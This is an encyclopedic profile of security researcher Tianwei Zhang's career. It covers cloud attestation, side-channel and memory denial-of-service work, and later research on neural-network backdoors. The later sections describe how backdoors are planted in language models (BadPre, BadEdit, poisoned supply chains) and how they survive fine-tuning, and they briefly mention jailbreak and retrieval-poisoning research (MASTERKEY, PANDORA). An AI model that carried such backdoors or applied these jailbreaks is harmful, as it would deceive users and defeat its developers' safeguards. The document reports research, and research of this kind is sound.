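# Tianwei Zhang: career and research, from cloud security at Princeton to AI security in Singapore

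## Education, posts, research group and honours

Tianwei Zhang is a computer security researcher at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore, where he is an associate professor and Provost's Chair in Computing. He studied physics in Beijing and took his doctorate at Princeton on the security of cloud computing. Since he joined NTU in 2019, much of his security work has been on how attackers can tamper with neural networks or steal from them and, more recently, on how people can misuse language models or make them misbehave. He also works mostly outside security on how to get more use out of the expensive processors that train AI models. His Princeton degree and NTU post distinguish him from several other researchers who publish under the same name.

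### Education and first job

Zhang received his bachelor's degree in physics from Peking University in 2011 and his PhD in electrical engineering from Princeton in 2017, according to *Faculty at CCDS*, the staff directory of NTU's College of Computing and Data Science. City University of Macau's *Professor Tianwei Zhang* dates the bachelor's degree to 2007, but 2011 is the better date because Zhang himself gives it on an older version of his homepage. The Macau page may list the year he started, since a four-year course finished in 2011 would have begun in 2007.

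Zhang most likely had an outside supervising arrangement with City University of Macau around 2022, rather than a second chair there. The university's page is headed "Professor" and describes him as a supervisor of master's and doctoral students, but it also gives his current position as assistant professor at NTU, with an NTU email address. Its newest publications date from 2022, and neither version of his homepage mentions a Macau post. The page is also the only source for a Princeton master's degree in 2013, which is plausible, since American doctoral programmes often award one along the way.

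Zhang's only physics paper, published in March 2012, is on how silicon nanowire transistors heat up as they run. By that December he was publishing on computer security with his doctoral adviser, Ruby B. Lee, who directs the Princeton Architecture Laboratory for Multimedia and Security. Before coming to Princeton in 1998, Lee was a chief architect at Hewlett-Packard, where, according to Princeton University's *Ruby B. Lee*, she helped define the processor design used in the company's servers. She specialises in building security into hardware, and Zhang's doctoral work on shared cloud servers started from that approach. She co-wrote every paper he lists from the end of 2012 to the end of 2019.

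From 2017 to 2019, Zhang was a software engineer at Amazon, where he worked on cloud computing, smart-home systems and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection). He kept publishing with Lee while there, and some of those papers already dealt with neural networks.

### Posts at NTU

Zhang joined NTU in 2019 as an assistant professor in what was then the School of Computer Science and Engineering. He was later promoted, but the exact date is uncertain. The older version of his homepage, which includes an award from 2024, still lists him as an assistant professor. The current version lists his new title and honours up to 2025.

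He now has three administrative roles besides his professorship. He became assistant dean for international engagement in 2025, and NTU's *Deanery at CCDS* lists him in that role. Since 2024 he has been deputy director of the Cyber Security Research Centre (CYSREN), which works with government agencies and companies on topics such as self-driving vehicle security, threat intelligence and cybersecurity governance. NTU's *Our People* lists Yang Liu, a frequent co-author of his, as the centre's executive director. Since 2023 Zhang has also been associate director of NTU's Centre in Computational Technologies for Finance under Yonggang Wen, with whom he has supervised two doctoral students.

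Zhang teaches cybersecurity to undergraduates and master's students. He writes, "I do research mainly for fun", and adds that he gets more satisfaction from seeing an idea built, tested and well documented than from publishing it.

### What the group works on

Zhang sorts his group's research into five themes, four of them about security. Papers in those four usually begin with a threat model, a statement of what the researchers assume an attacker knows, controls and wants. The significance of the results depends heavily on these assumptions. An attack that needs a copy of the victim's software is less worrying than one that works from outside, and a defence that stops the attacker its designers had in mind may fail against a better-informed one.

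The oldest research theme is the security of computer hardware and clouds. A cloud customer typically rents a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that usually shares a physical server with other customers' VMs. This sharing can allow a side-channel attack, in which an attacker learns a secret from physical or timing traces of a computation, such as which parts of a shared cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor) it used. Because customers can't inspect the server themselves, part of the remedy is attestation, a signed report that lets them check a machine's state remotely.

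The second theme, deep learning security, covers how people can attack, copy or corrupt neural networks. A recurring subject is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except those with a particular sticker.

Generative AI safety covers models that produce text, images, video or sound, and the chatbots and agents that companies build on them. Much of the group's work on language models concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The group also works on ways to trace generated material to its origin, for example with watermarks in AI-made video.

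The fourth security theme is robots and self-driving vehicles. These machines act on sensor readings, so an attacker who can feed a car false readings may be able to steer it without breaking into its computer. Zhang and his co-authors have studied such attacks and ways to detect them, as well as flaws in the software that robots use to exchange messages.

The group's remaining research theme is efficiency. The group builds systems that divide the processors of a large data centre among the many people who want to train models on them. This work shares staff and funding with the group's other research, and one of its papers won the most prominent award of Zhang's career so far.

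### People and money

After the August 2025 intake, the group had 14 doctoral students, five of them new, and three visiting students from Chinese universities. Nine people completed doctorates with Zhang between 2023 and 2025, and six of them stayed in research institutions. Qinghao Hu became a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Wei Gao at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Xingshuo Han joined the faculty of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Ke Jiang moved to the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. Gelei Deng, first author of several of the group's best-known papers on language models, and Kangjie Chen, who wrote his thesis on backdoors, took posts at the Digital Trust Centre at NTU. The other three went into industry, two at Huawei and one at cynapse.ai. At least four former research fellows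 now hold faculty positions in China.

As the group has grown, Zhang's role in the papers he publishes has changed. From 2014 to 2016 he published one conference paper a year, each time as first author. Between February and October 2025 he co-authored 31. One person could not do the experiments for that many papers in nine months, so on most of them he was presumably a supervisor or collaborator.

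Singapore's public research programmes account for about two-thirds of the 18 grants that Zhang lists since 2019, and he leads 14 of the 18. One of the public grants, from the National Research Foundation for 2024 to 2026, funds a project on efficient defences against side-channel attacks, a subject he worked on at Princeton. The motor industry also sponsors his research. Zhang led a project from 2019 to 2025 in the laboratory that NTU runs with Continental, the German parts maker, and two more on protecting autonomous vehicles with Desay, a Chinese maker of car electronics. S-Lab, an NTU laboratory for AI research, has funded work on scheduling since 2020.

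### Lucid

The best-known result of that last grant is Lucid, a scheduler for training neural networks. Training runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A company or university usually connects many GPUs in a cluster shared by many users, and the scheduler decides which job runs where and when. Users rarely know how long a job will take, and many jobs leave much of a GPU idle while they occupy it. Earlier schedulers often dealt with these problems by pausing and restarting jobs or by requiring users to alter their training code, which makes them awkward to install in a working data centre.

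Lucid schedules jobs without changing the user's code. It first runs each new job for a short trial period to measure how heavily the job uses the GPU. Jobs with bugs also tend to fail early as a result, so their owners soon find out. Lucid then places two jobs on the same GPU when the measurements suggest that they won't interfere with each other. It estimates each job's length from the records of earlier jobs and gives priority to those that should need little GPU time. It makes these choices using simple statistical models, such as decision trees, which an operator can read to see why a job is waiting.

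Hu and his co-authors tested Lucid on 14 kinds of training workload and on the job records of a real cluster. They reported that it cut the average time to complete a job by a factor of up to 1.3, which would shorten a 13-hour average to 10 hours, compared with Tiresias, a leading scheduler that interrupts running jobs. The best-case gain is moderate, but Lucid achieved it without such interruptions.

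*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Lucid pairs jobs based on the short trial and cannot detect or separate jobs that turn out to slow each other down. The paper's scheduler reads each job's log, compares the job's speed before and after pairing, and evicts one of the two jobs if the slowdown is too great. An evicted job loses its training progress, so it is never paired again. The scheduler also replaces Lucid's estimate of a job's length with the average length of similar past jobs, and uses Lucid's method when it finds no match.

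### Honours

Lucid won a Distinguished Paper Award in 2023 at ASPLOS, a leading conference on computer architecture, programming languages and operating systems. It was the university's first paper at the conference, according to NTU (2022), and the award was the first for researchers in Singapore in the conference's 28-year history, according to NTU (2023). Hu and Meng Zhang, both doctoral students at the time, wrote the paper with Wen, Tianwei Zhang, and Peng Sun of the Chinese AI company SenseTime (ASPLOS, 2023).

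Four awards followed in 2024, all for work on language models. *The Earth is Flat because...*, a study of whether persistent argument can make a model accept false claims, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, the main conference on language processing. PentestGPT, which uses language models for penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses), won a Distinguished Artifact Award at the USENIX Security Symposium. Artifact awards honour the code and data that researchers release with a paper. GenderCARE, a method for measuring and reducing gender bias in language models, won the equivalent award at CCS, another large security conference. PANDORA, a way of jailbreaking customised chatbots by planting text in the documents they draw on, won a prize at a smaller venue, the AISCC workshop.

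The earlier prizes cover more of the group's themes. In 2021, a paper on a method for detecting faults and attacks in lane-following cars won the Most Innovative Paper Award at the ISPA conference. A paper on watermarks that let the owner of a neural network prove ownership won a best-paper award at ICDIS in 2022, and a paper on a system that retrieves encrypted files from the cloud without exposing their contents won one at BigDataSecurity in 2023.

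Members of Zhang's group were first authors on six of these eight papers. Kunsheng Tang, first author of GenderCARE, and Rongwu Xu, first author of the ACL paper, came from outside the group. Computer science papers usually list the senior supervisor last, as Zhang is on Lucid, the lane-following paper and the file-retrieval system. On the four language-model papers he is listed earlier, among several senior collaborators, so those awards are weaker evidence of his own contribution than the ASPLOS award.

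Zhang has received two individual honours. He was named Best Associate Editor of the journal *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology* in 2022 according to the older version of his homepage, and in 2023 according to the current one. The dates may differ only because one is the year of service and the other the year of the prize. In 2025 he received the Nanyang Research Award in the young investigator category. The award is one of a set of prizes that NTU founded in 2005 and describes in *Celebrating Faculty Excellence* (2025) as its highest honours for faculty and staff.

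## Doctoral research at Princeton on shared cloud servers

Cloud customers can monitor their own VMs, but not their neighbours' VMs or the hypervisor, the software that runs all the VMs on a server and divides the hardware among them. Any neighbour may be hostile. Zhang's doctoral work was about how a customer could find out whether a VM was safe, and how much harm a hostile neighbour could do. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a review of 118 studies of cloud security, still lists spying through a shared cache among the ways the isolation between customers can break down.

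### CloudMonatt

At ISCA, a leading conference on computer architecture, Zhang and Lee presented CloudMonatt in 2015, a system that lets customers check on their VMs. Earlier attestation schemes typically computed a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a server's software as it started, and compared it with the fingerprint of a clean copy. This shows that the server loaded the right software, but not what has happened since or what other VMs on the server are doing. It also doesn't show things a customer is likely to want to know, such as whether a VM is getting the processor time it should. Other researchers had proposed attesting properties of this kind instead of fingerprints. Zhang and Lee described CloudMonatt as the first working version for VMs.

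The system has four parties. The customer asks for a check. The cloud controller manages the cloud and tracks which server hosts each VM. The attestation server selects what to measure and interprets the results, and the cloud server hosts the VM and takes the measurements.

The customer sends the controller the VM's identifier, the property to check and a nonce (a number used only once). The controller looks up the VM's location and passes the request to the attestation server, which translates the property into a list of measurements and requests them from the cloud server. On the cloud server, a monitor module takes the measurements, and a trust module stores them, hashes them together with the request and signs the result. The attestation server verifies the signature, interprets the measurements and signs a report. The controller checks this report, signs it and sends it to the customer.

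Each stage of the report's path has its own nonce, so an attacker on the network can't pass off an old, favorable report as a new one. The trust module also signs with a fresh key for every request, because a permanent key would show which server hosts the VM and help an attacker who wanted to rent space on the same server.

The hard part is turning low-level measurements into a conclusion about security. To check for hidden malware, for example, the cloud server reads the VM's memory from outside and lists the tasks it finds. Any task missing from the VM's own operating system's list is probably hidden malware. Zhang and Lee also built a covert channel, in which a program in one VM secretly signals to another. Theirs used the processor in long bursts for a 1 and short bursts for a 0. The cloud server measures how long the bursts last. An ordinary VM's burst lengths typically have one peak,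 at the scheduler's default of 30 milliseconds, while a signalling VM's have two.

Processor availability is the simplest example. The cloud server measures how long the VM has been running on a processor, and the attestation server divides this by the elapsed time. A VM that ran for five seconds out of ten scores 50%. The attestation server treats a very small ratio as a sign that another VM is starving this one. The ratio alone can't distinguish a starved VM from an idle one, so it is informative only when the VM has work to do.

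Zhang and Lee tested this by making two VMs share a processor. When one VM ran ordinary processor-heavy work, the other (the victim) got its fair share of 50% and its programs took twice as long. Zhang and Lee then wrote an attack that exploits how the hypervisor's scheduler sets priorities, so that the hostile VM keeps going to the front of the queue. The victim's programs now took more than ten times as long, which implies that they got less than a tenth of the processor.

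When a check fails, the controller can terminate, suspend or migrate the VM. Termination is the quickest, but the customer loses the use of the VM. The controller can resume a suspended VM later if further checks show that the server has recovered. It can also migrate the VM to another server that supports the properties the customer asked for, if one is available. Migration is best for keeping a service running, but it was the slowest of the three in tests, so a fast attack may do its damage before the move is complete.

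The prototype ran on three servers with a modified version of the open-source cloud software OpenStack. One server acted as controller and attestation server, and the other two hosted VMs. Attestation added about 20% to VM launch time, mainly because of network messages. Once a VM was running, checks as frequent as every five seconds did not slow its programs. However, that test covered only processor availability, which the hypervisor can measure while switching between VMs anyway. Zhang and Lee acknowledge that other measurements could reduce performance. A test on three servers is also weak evidence of performance in a data centre with thousands, although the design allows for extra attestation servers.

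The system is useful only if nobody can forge a report. Zhang and Lee therefore modelled the exchange of messages in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. In a longer 2018 paper, *Design, Implementation and Verification of Cloud Architecture*, they found that an attacker who controls the whole network can't alter a report unnoticed, provided that certain components are trustworthy. On the cloud server, these are the monitor module, the trust module and the connection between them. Reports remain protected even if the software that relays messages to and from the attestation server is hostile.

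The proof also depends on the controller and the attestation server, both of which the cloud provider runs. CloudMonatt therefore protects customers from eavesdroppers and from malicious customers on the same server, but not from a dishonest provider. Some of the monitoring tools run in the hypervisor, so an attacker who took over the hypervisor could falsify the measurements unless the provider had protected them by other means.

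The trust module was meant to be new hardware, but Zhang and Lee emulated it in software for the prototype. "Hardware security" is a loose label for Zhang's doctoral research, because the weaknesses he studied come from sharing hardware but his remedies were mostly software for existing processors. Lee had earlier helped design caches that resist side-channel attacks, which would have required new chips. Zhang's next two projects needed no new hardware, and he and his co-authors presented this as an advantage because a cloud company could adopt them quickly.

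### CloudRadar

CloudRadar, from 2016, detects cache side-channel attacks between VMs. A hostile VM repeatedly times its own memory accesses. The timings change when the victim uses the same parts of the cache, and with enough of them the attacker may be able to work out the victim's encryption key. Since the attacker makes only ordinary memory accesses, the attack looks much like any program that uses a lot of memory. Zhang and Lee worked on this problem with Yinqian Zhang of Ohio State University, who had co-written a 2012 study on extracting keys from a neighbouring VM.

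Most detectors either look for the signatures of known attacks, which attackers can evade with small changes, or look for anything abnormal, which tends to raise false alarms about harmless programs. In *CloudRadar*, Zhang, Zhang and Lee (2016) used signatures to recognise the victim's encryption programs, which the victim has no reason to disguise, and looked for abnormal behaviour only in the neighbours. They reasoned that an attacker learns nothing unless its own cache use changes when the victim encrypts something, and that the cloud company should be able to see that change too.

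CloudRadar reads hardware performance counters, processor registers that count events such as cache misses. Engineers normally use them to find out why software is slow. Every 100 microseconds, CloudRadar counts the branch instructions (points where a program may jump to a different place in its code) that the protected VM executes, and it compares the sequence of counts with stored signatures. The signatures come from the start-up phase of each encryption program, which is the same whatever the key or the message.

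CloudRadar counts cache hits and misses in the neighbouring VMs every millisecond. When it detects an encryption program, it compares a few counts from just before the detection with an equal number from just after. If every later count exceeds every earlier one by more than a set threshold, it raises an alarm and then moves the suspect VM to another processor or server.

In tests with six encryption programs, CloudRadar recognised nearly all of them without mistaking other software for encryption. With suitable thresholds, it also detected every run of the two kinds of cache attack tested. When it compared one count from before the victim began to encrypt with one from after, the false-positive rate was as high as 20% to 30%, because harmless programs sometimes changed their activity at the same moment. Comparing five counts from before with five from after brought the rate close to zero,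 but detection then took about five milliseconds instead of one. That is probably still fast enough, since an attacker usually needs to observe several encryptions to recover a key. However, the harmless programs tested were common Linux commands, and the software in a busy cloud may be harder to distinguish from an attack.

CloudRadar slowed programs by no more than 5%, not counting the three processor cores it reserves. Zhang and colleagues admit that this leaves less room for customers' VMs, though they argue that public clouds typically use less than 20% of their capacity. They also concede that most processors have only about six counters, so CloudRadar has to monitor the neighbours in turn and may miss attacks on a crowded server. An attacker who works slowly might also escape detection, but would need much longer to recover a key.

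In *CacheShield*, Briongos, Irazoqui, Malagón and colleagues (2017) criticised the three dedicated cores and argued that attackers could fool a detector that monitors them. Their tool monitors only the program that needs protection, because every cache attack known at the time caused extra cache misses in that program. Customers can run it inside their own VMs if the cloud company gives them access to the performance counters, but most companies then gave that access only to customers who rented a whole machine.

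Later criticism was about relying on performance counters at all. Kosasih (2023), in *A Tale of Unrealized Hope*, reviewed 48 such detectors and found that researchers had mostly tested them on published demonstration attacks, which are not designed to avoid detection. Only eight of the 48 papers included tests against any kind of modified attack. CloudRadar does fairly well on one of Kosasih's criteria because its paper is among the minority that report how quickly the detector catches an attack. But the paper leaves designing and detecting evasive attacks to future work.

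In *SoK* (2024), Kosasih, Feng and colleagues then hid an attack inside a modified harmless program. The attack still worked, and the counters showed no statistically significant change. The team concluded that this way of detecting side-channel attacks is "not yet ready for real-world deployment". Their co-author Yuval Yarom had supplied attack code for the CloudRadar tests.

Kosasih's 2023 tests did not include CloudRadar, which may be harder to evade than most detectors because it also monitors the victim's activity. But it relies on the same kind of counter, so if an attack leaves no trace there, CloudRadar has nothing to correlate with the victim's encryption.

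### Memory denial of service

The same three authors also studied attacks that slow a victim's VM down rather than steal its data. The hypervisor stops VMs from reading one another's memory, but they still share caches and the connections that carry data to and from memory. A hostile VM can overload or block these, so that the victim has to wait for its own data. In *Memory DoS Attacks in Multi-tenant Clouds*, Zhang, Zhang and Lee (2016) tried this in Amazon's commercial cloud, renting both the attacking and the victim VMs. They presented the work at the security conference AsiaCCS in 2017 as *DoS attacks on your memory in the cloud*.

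The first target was Hadoop, software that splits a large data-processing job among many machines. A single hostile VM, placed beside one machine in a cluster of 20, made the whole job take up to 3.7 times as long, presumably because the other machines had to wait for the one it slowed.

The second target was an online shop running on five VMs, each on a different server. Its response time rose 38-fold when the attackers had a hostile VM on all five servers, which would be difficult to arrange against a real company. Attacking only the web servers still made responses 17 times slower, while attacking any other single part of the shop at most doubled the response time. Each attacking VM cost about five US cents an hour. When the researchers contacted cloud companies, the replies suggested that none of them had a defence.

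The proposed defence reuses the structure of CloudMonatt. The cloud server records how the protected VM uses memory, the attestation server checks for signs of an attack, and the controller acts on the result. To detect an attack, the system compares two sets of 100 measurements, one from normal running and one from a period when the neighbours can do little harm. To get this baseline, the system slows the neighbours down for one second in every 30, because pausing them would be unfair.

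The system uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how far apart the two sets' distributions are. For each level of memory use, the test compares the share of measurements in each set that are at or below that level. The largest difference between the two shares is the test statistic, *D*. The system treats any *D* above 0.276 as abnormal, a level that chance alone would exceed about once in 1,000 tests.

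After four abnormal results in a row, the system takes a new baseline and looks for the attacker by slowing half of the suspects at a time, which finds one attacker among eight neighbours in three rounds. It then limits the attacker to one-sixteenth of its normal running time. In the paper's tests, the system detected every attack. The more damaging of two attacks had made the victim run up to seven times slower, and the limit cut the victim's loss of performance to 14% or less. Taking the baselines slowed the neighbours by less than 5%.

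This method works only if a program's memory use stays fairly steady when nobody is attacking it. In *A Study on the Impact of Memory DoS Attacks on Cloud Applications*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2022) found that it often doesn't. They ran the detector with its original settings on nine common cloud workloads, with no attack under way, and it signalled an attack between 20% and just over 60% of the time. Zhang and his co-authors had measured its accuracy only on the four types of server in their online shop. The false alarm rate was highest for TeraSort, the sorting program on which Zhang's team had recorded the largest slowdown of Hadoop.

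These figures may overstate the problem. Li and colleagues counted four abnormal results in a row as an alarm, whereas the original design checks against a new baseline at that point. But a program whose memory use keeps changing could fail that check too.

Li and colleagues proposed three replacements. The first learns the normal range of a program's cache activity and flags anything outside it. The second looks for repetitive programs whose cycles have become longer. The third uses a neural network, and worked best against attackers who vary their behaviour. The new detectors were up to 65% better at not flagging harmless activity, and up to 40% faster at spotting attacks. The first two need a profile of each program in advance. Zhang and his co-authors had avoided such profiles so that their defence would work with any software a customer ran.

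## From cloud servers to neural networks and backdoors

Zhang's research moved from clouds to neural networks in three papers with Lee. The first, from 2018, used a neural network to study caches. The second, from 2019, was about detecting changes to a neural network on somebody else's server. The third, also from 2019, was about recovering the private data that users feed into a neural network. Zhang gave no affiliation on the first two, so he probably wrote them outside his job at Amazon. He was at NTU by the time of the third.

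### A neural network as a measuring tool

It is hard to measure how much a cache side-channel attack reveals, or how much a defence helps. Researchers can rebuild an attack and try it, but this is slow, and some defences need new hardware. Several earlier measures also assumed a linear relationship between what the attacker sees and what the victim does.

Zhang, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Analyzing Cache Side Channels Using Deep Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to act as the attacker. The network takes what the attacker observes in each of 64 parts of the cache during one round of spying and predicts which parts the victim used, and in what order. The team trained it on 6,400 rounds and tested it on 640 new ones. They measured leakage as the share of the victim's memory accesses that the network predicted correctly. The rounds came from a simple simulation of the cache, so the team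 didn't have to run a real attack or build a chip to collect them.

With no defence, the network reached 100% accuracy if the attacker checked the cache as often as the victim used it. Accuracy was about 50% if the attacker could watch only half of the relevant area. Dividing the cache between the attacker's and victim's programs brought accuracy close to zero, and constantly changing where each program's data goes reduced it roughly to the level of guessing. Removing random data from the cache was a weaker defence, and even with 16 removals per round, the network predicted about 10% of accesses.

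The team compared these results with more detailed simulations of an attack on an encryption program. On an ordinary cache, the attack narrowed one byte of the key from 256 possible values to eight. It revealed nothing useful on a divided or reshuffled cache, but still revealed some information when the cache removed data at random. The two methods therefore identify the same defences as stronger, though this doesn't confirm the exact percentages. The model also gives the attacker an advantage by assuming they know how many times the victim used the cache in each round.

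### Checking a model in the cloud

The next paper was about companies that train a neural network and pay a cloud provider to run it. An intruder could alter the network during upload or in storage. For example, a backdoor in a face-recognition system could make it identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as one authorised person. The provider might also secretly substitute a compressed version to save money. In both cases the network would still handle ordinary inputs well, so the customer might not notice.

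Attestation is little help against a dishonest provider, which can report the fingerprint of the original file while running a different one. CloudMonatt had the same weakness. In *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, He, Zhang and Lee proposed a check that needs only the answers the service gives to any user. The customer prepares a few images whose labels are likely to change if anyone alters the network, records the original network's answers, and later sends the same images to the cloud. A different answer means the network has changed.

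This check shows less than a trustworthy attestation would. It reveals nothing about the server or its other tenants. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), an extended version of the paper, leaves attacks on the software that runs the network to other tools. The check also can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, so the customer needs new images after every update.

To find suitable images, the customer looks for inputs that make the network's output as sensitive as possible to its parameters. Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the network's outputs for image *x*, where *W* is the set of parameters to protect. If someone changes the parameters by a small amount Δ*w*, output *i* changes by approximately

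(∂*f*ᵢ/∂*W*)ᵀ Δ*w*

The customer doesn't know Δ*w* in advance, but can calculate the gradient ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*W*, which shows how strongly the output responds to each parameter. The sensitivity of an image is the sum of the squared lengths of these gradients:

*S*(*x*) = Σᵢ ‖∂*f*ᵢ(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²

The method starts with an ordinary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase *S*, while keeping the result close to the original so that it doesn't attract attention. A high *S* doesn't guarantee detection, because some parameter changes have effects that cancel out, and these may go undetected even with an image that is very sensitive to most other changes.

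One image also can't cover the whole network, because if a neuron is inactive for that image, small changes to the weights it feeds into don't affect the output. He and his co-authors therefore generated many candidate images and chose a small set, adding at each step the image that activated the most neurons not yet covered. In the face-recognition test, ten images activated about 80% of the neurons the team monitored.

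The table gives the share of trials in which the altered network labeled at least one image differently. The figures are from He and colleagues, rounded to two decimal places.

| Change to the network | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 94.07% | 99.78% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign read as any other sign | 87.74% | 99.96% | 99.99% | 100% |
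| Stop sign read as a 100 km/h limit | 97.80% | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed image classifier | 51.07% | 84.44% | 95.28% | 99.96% |

Ordinary images can also expose a change, but it takes many more of them. To reduce the chance of missing the speed-limit attack to one in 100 million, the customer would need 309 ordinary images or three sensitive ones. Cloud companies often charge for each query, so using fewer images can lower the customer's bill. The method raised no false alarms because an unaltered network always gives the same answer to the same image.

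The team repeated each test 10,000 times, but described only one network and dataset for each kind of change. The percentages are therefore better evidence about those four cases than about tampering in general. The team calculated sensitivity only for the network's last layer, because every attack they knew of changed that layer.

A provider that recognises the test images can answer them with a saved copy of the original network and use the altered one for all other queries. The 2019 paper assumed that natural-looking images would go unnoticed, but Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, found that when the provider knew which method the customer was using, a detector caught 99.8% of the images made with their version of the 2019 method and flagged almost no genuine ones. The images were also less sensitive to changes in the network than the earlier results suggest.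 Across 270 altered networks, some with backdoors, their labels changed only about six percentage points more often than those of ordinary images. The method may still catch an intruder who doesn't control the service, but passing the test is weak evidence that a provider is honest.

### Recovering private inputs

The third paper is about an untrustworthy cloud operator who tries to learn what users send. A phone or small sensor may be too weak to run a whole neural network, so some systems run the first few layers on the device and the rest in the cloud. The device sends the cloud intermediate numbers instead of the original photograph, which is supposed to be more private.

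In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee showed that the cloud can often reconstruct the photograph. Their attacker runs its part of the network correctly and never breaks into the device. If the attacker knows the device's layers, it can search for a natural-looking image that would produce the same intermediate numbers. If it can only send test inputs through those layers, it can train a second network to turn the numbers back into images. If it can do neither, it can train a substitute for the layers and run the same search on it.

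The team scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original, and treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. The table gives scores for small colour photographs by the number of convolutional layers (which pick out local patterns) the device ran. In the second and third rows, the attacker also has the network's training data, and in the third row the attacker knows the structure of the device's layers too.

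| What the attacker can do | 1 layer | 4 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the device's layers | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Send test inputs through them | 0.999 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Neither | 0.910 | 0.175 | 0.042 |

Similar images worked about as well as the exact training data. But when the attacker had to train on random noise, the score for four layers in the second row fell from 0.694 to 0.293.

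He and colleagues recommend keeping at least one fully connected layer on the device, because it mixes information from the whole image and makes the process much harder to reverse. But system designers usually run those layers in the cloud to save power on the device. The experiments used only small images and fairly small networks, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on detailed photographs. The conference paper concentrated on attacks. In 2021, He, Lee and Zhang published a journal version that also covered protection.

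### Backdoors with Kangjie Chen

Sensitive-sample fingerprinting only helps customers who have a clean copy of the network for comparison. Many users never have one, because they download a model that somebody else trained. Kangjie Chen, Zhang's doctoral student from 2020 to 2025, studied what a dishonest supplier could do to such users. Chen's first papers with Zhang were about copying and watermarking models that learn by trial and error. His thesis was *Backdoor in Deep Learning: New Threats and Opportunities*.

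*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021), which Chen presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2022, describes a backdoor attack on pre-trained language models. Developers take such a model, trained on a large amount of general text, and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) for their own task. Earlier attacks of this kind required the attacker to know the task in advance. In *BadPre*, the attacker publishes the model without knowing what anyone will use it for. The attacker doesn't control the fine-tuning but can send text to the finished system. The backdoor can survive fine-tuning because the developer's data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model doesn't learn to ignore it.

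Chen and colleagues planted the backdoor in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and tested it on ten kinds of task. They reported that the trigger reduced performance by up to 100%, while the models worked normally on text without it. However, they noted that training the backdoor for longer generally strengthened the attack but worsened performance on ordinary text.

BadPre also gives the attacker little control over the result. *UOR* (2023), which presents a rival attack, criticises BadPre for mainly disrupting a model rather than making it give an answer the attacker chose. This matters less when there are only two possible answers. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) used the released BadPre model to test a defence on two such tasks, both classifying reviews as positive or negative. It treats BadPre as able to force a chosen label if the attacker first tries several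 triggers to find one that works.

In later work, Zhang and his coauthors were less confident that backdoors like BadPre survive. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2025), Hao Wang, Shangwei Guo, Zhang and three others argued that fine-tuning easily erased existing backdoors in pre-trained models, and that those backdoors worked on only some tasks. Their own attack makes the model represent any input containing the trigger almost exactly as it represents an example of the attacker's target. They reported success rates close to 100% on most tasks they tried. Developers who download a model therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

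The attack in Clean-image Backdoor, from 2023, needs no access to the model. The target is a model that lists all the objects in a picture. The attacker is someone who labels its training images, such as a worker at an outside annotation company. This person can change the labels but not the pictures, so the trigger is a combination of objects that already appears in some of them. Chen, Zhang and their co-authors reported a success rate of 98%, with little effect on other images. Inspecting the pictures for tampering would find nothing, so a company would have to check the labels. ICLR placed the paper in its top 5%.

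Yanzhou Li led BadEdit (2024), with Chen, Zhang and Yang Liu among the co-authors. It plants a backdoor in a language model through model editing, a technique that changes a few weights directly, usually to correct a fact. The attacker needs a copy of the model and a way to get people to use the altered version, for example by publishing it online. Planting the backdoor took only 15 examples and much less time than retraining. On GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two openly available models, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time with little loss of normal performance, and the backdoor survived later fine-tuning. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

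### A defence for compressed models

Zhang's group has also worked on defences, including DeepSweep (2021), which alters images to disrupt backdoors, and Model X-ray (2024), which checks how a model divides inputs into classes for signs of a backdoor. A third defence, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2024, deals with backdoors that appear only after compression. Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with less precision. An attacker can exploit the rounding so that the full model behaves normally and passes a security check, but the compressed one contains a working backdoor. Boheng Li, the paper's first author, joined Zhang's group as a doctoral student the month after the conference.

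Li and his co-authors found that compressing such a model shifts the activity of the neurons involved in the backdoor, even for harmless images. Their method adjusts the compressed model layer by layer until its activity matches the full model's again. It also estimates the activity that images with the trigger would produce, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger. In their experiments on image classifiers, the method worked against the backdoors tested.

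However, the method assumes that the full model is safe to imitate. If an attacker has already planted a working backdoor in that model, as in BadPre or BadEdit, matching it would preserve the backdoor. The estimate also relies on statistics that many image classifiers store in their normalisation layers but most language models don't, so the method would need changes before it could protect a compressed chatbot.

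## Language models, agents and Zhang's stated views on AI safety

Zhang did his best-known work on chatbots at NTU with Yang Liu, a professor of computer science, and two doctoral students, Gelei Deng and Yi Liu. In 2023 they and their co-authors released PentestGPT and MASTERKEY, a system that generates jailbreaks.

### The collaborators

Deng did his PhD from 2020 to 2024 under both Zhang and Yang Liu. He is a certified penetration tester and has worked as one for Singapore government agencies, which probably explains PentestGPT's subject. He has also done red-teaming for OpenAI as a contractor, which means testing a system by looking for inputs that make it fail or cause harm.

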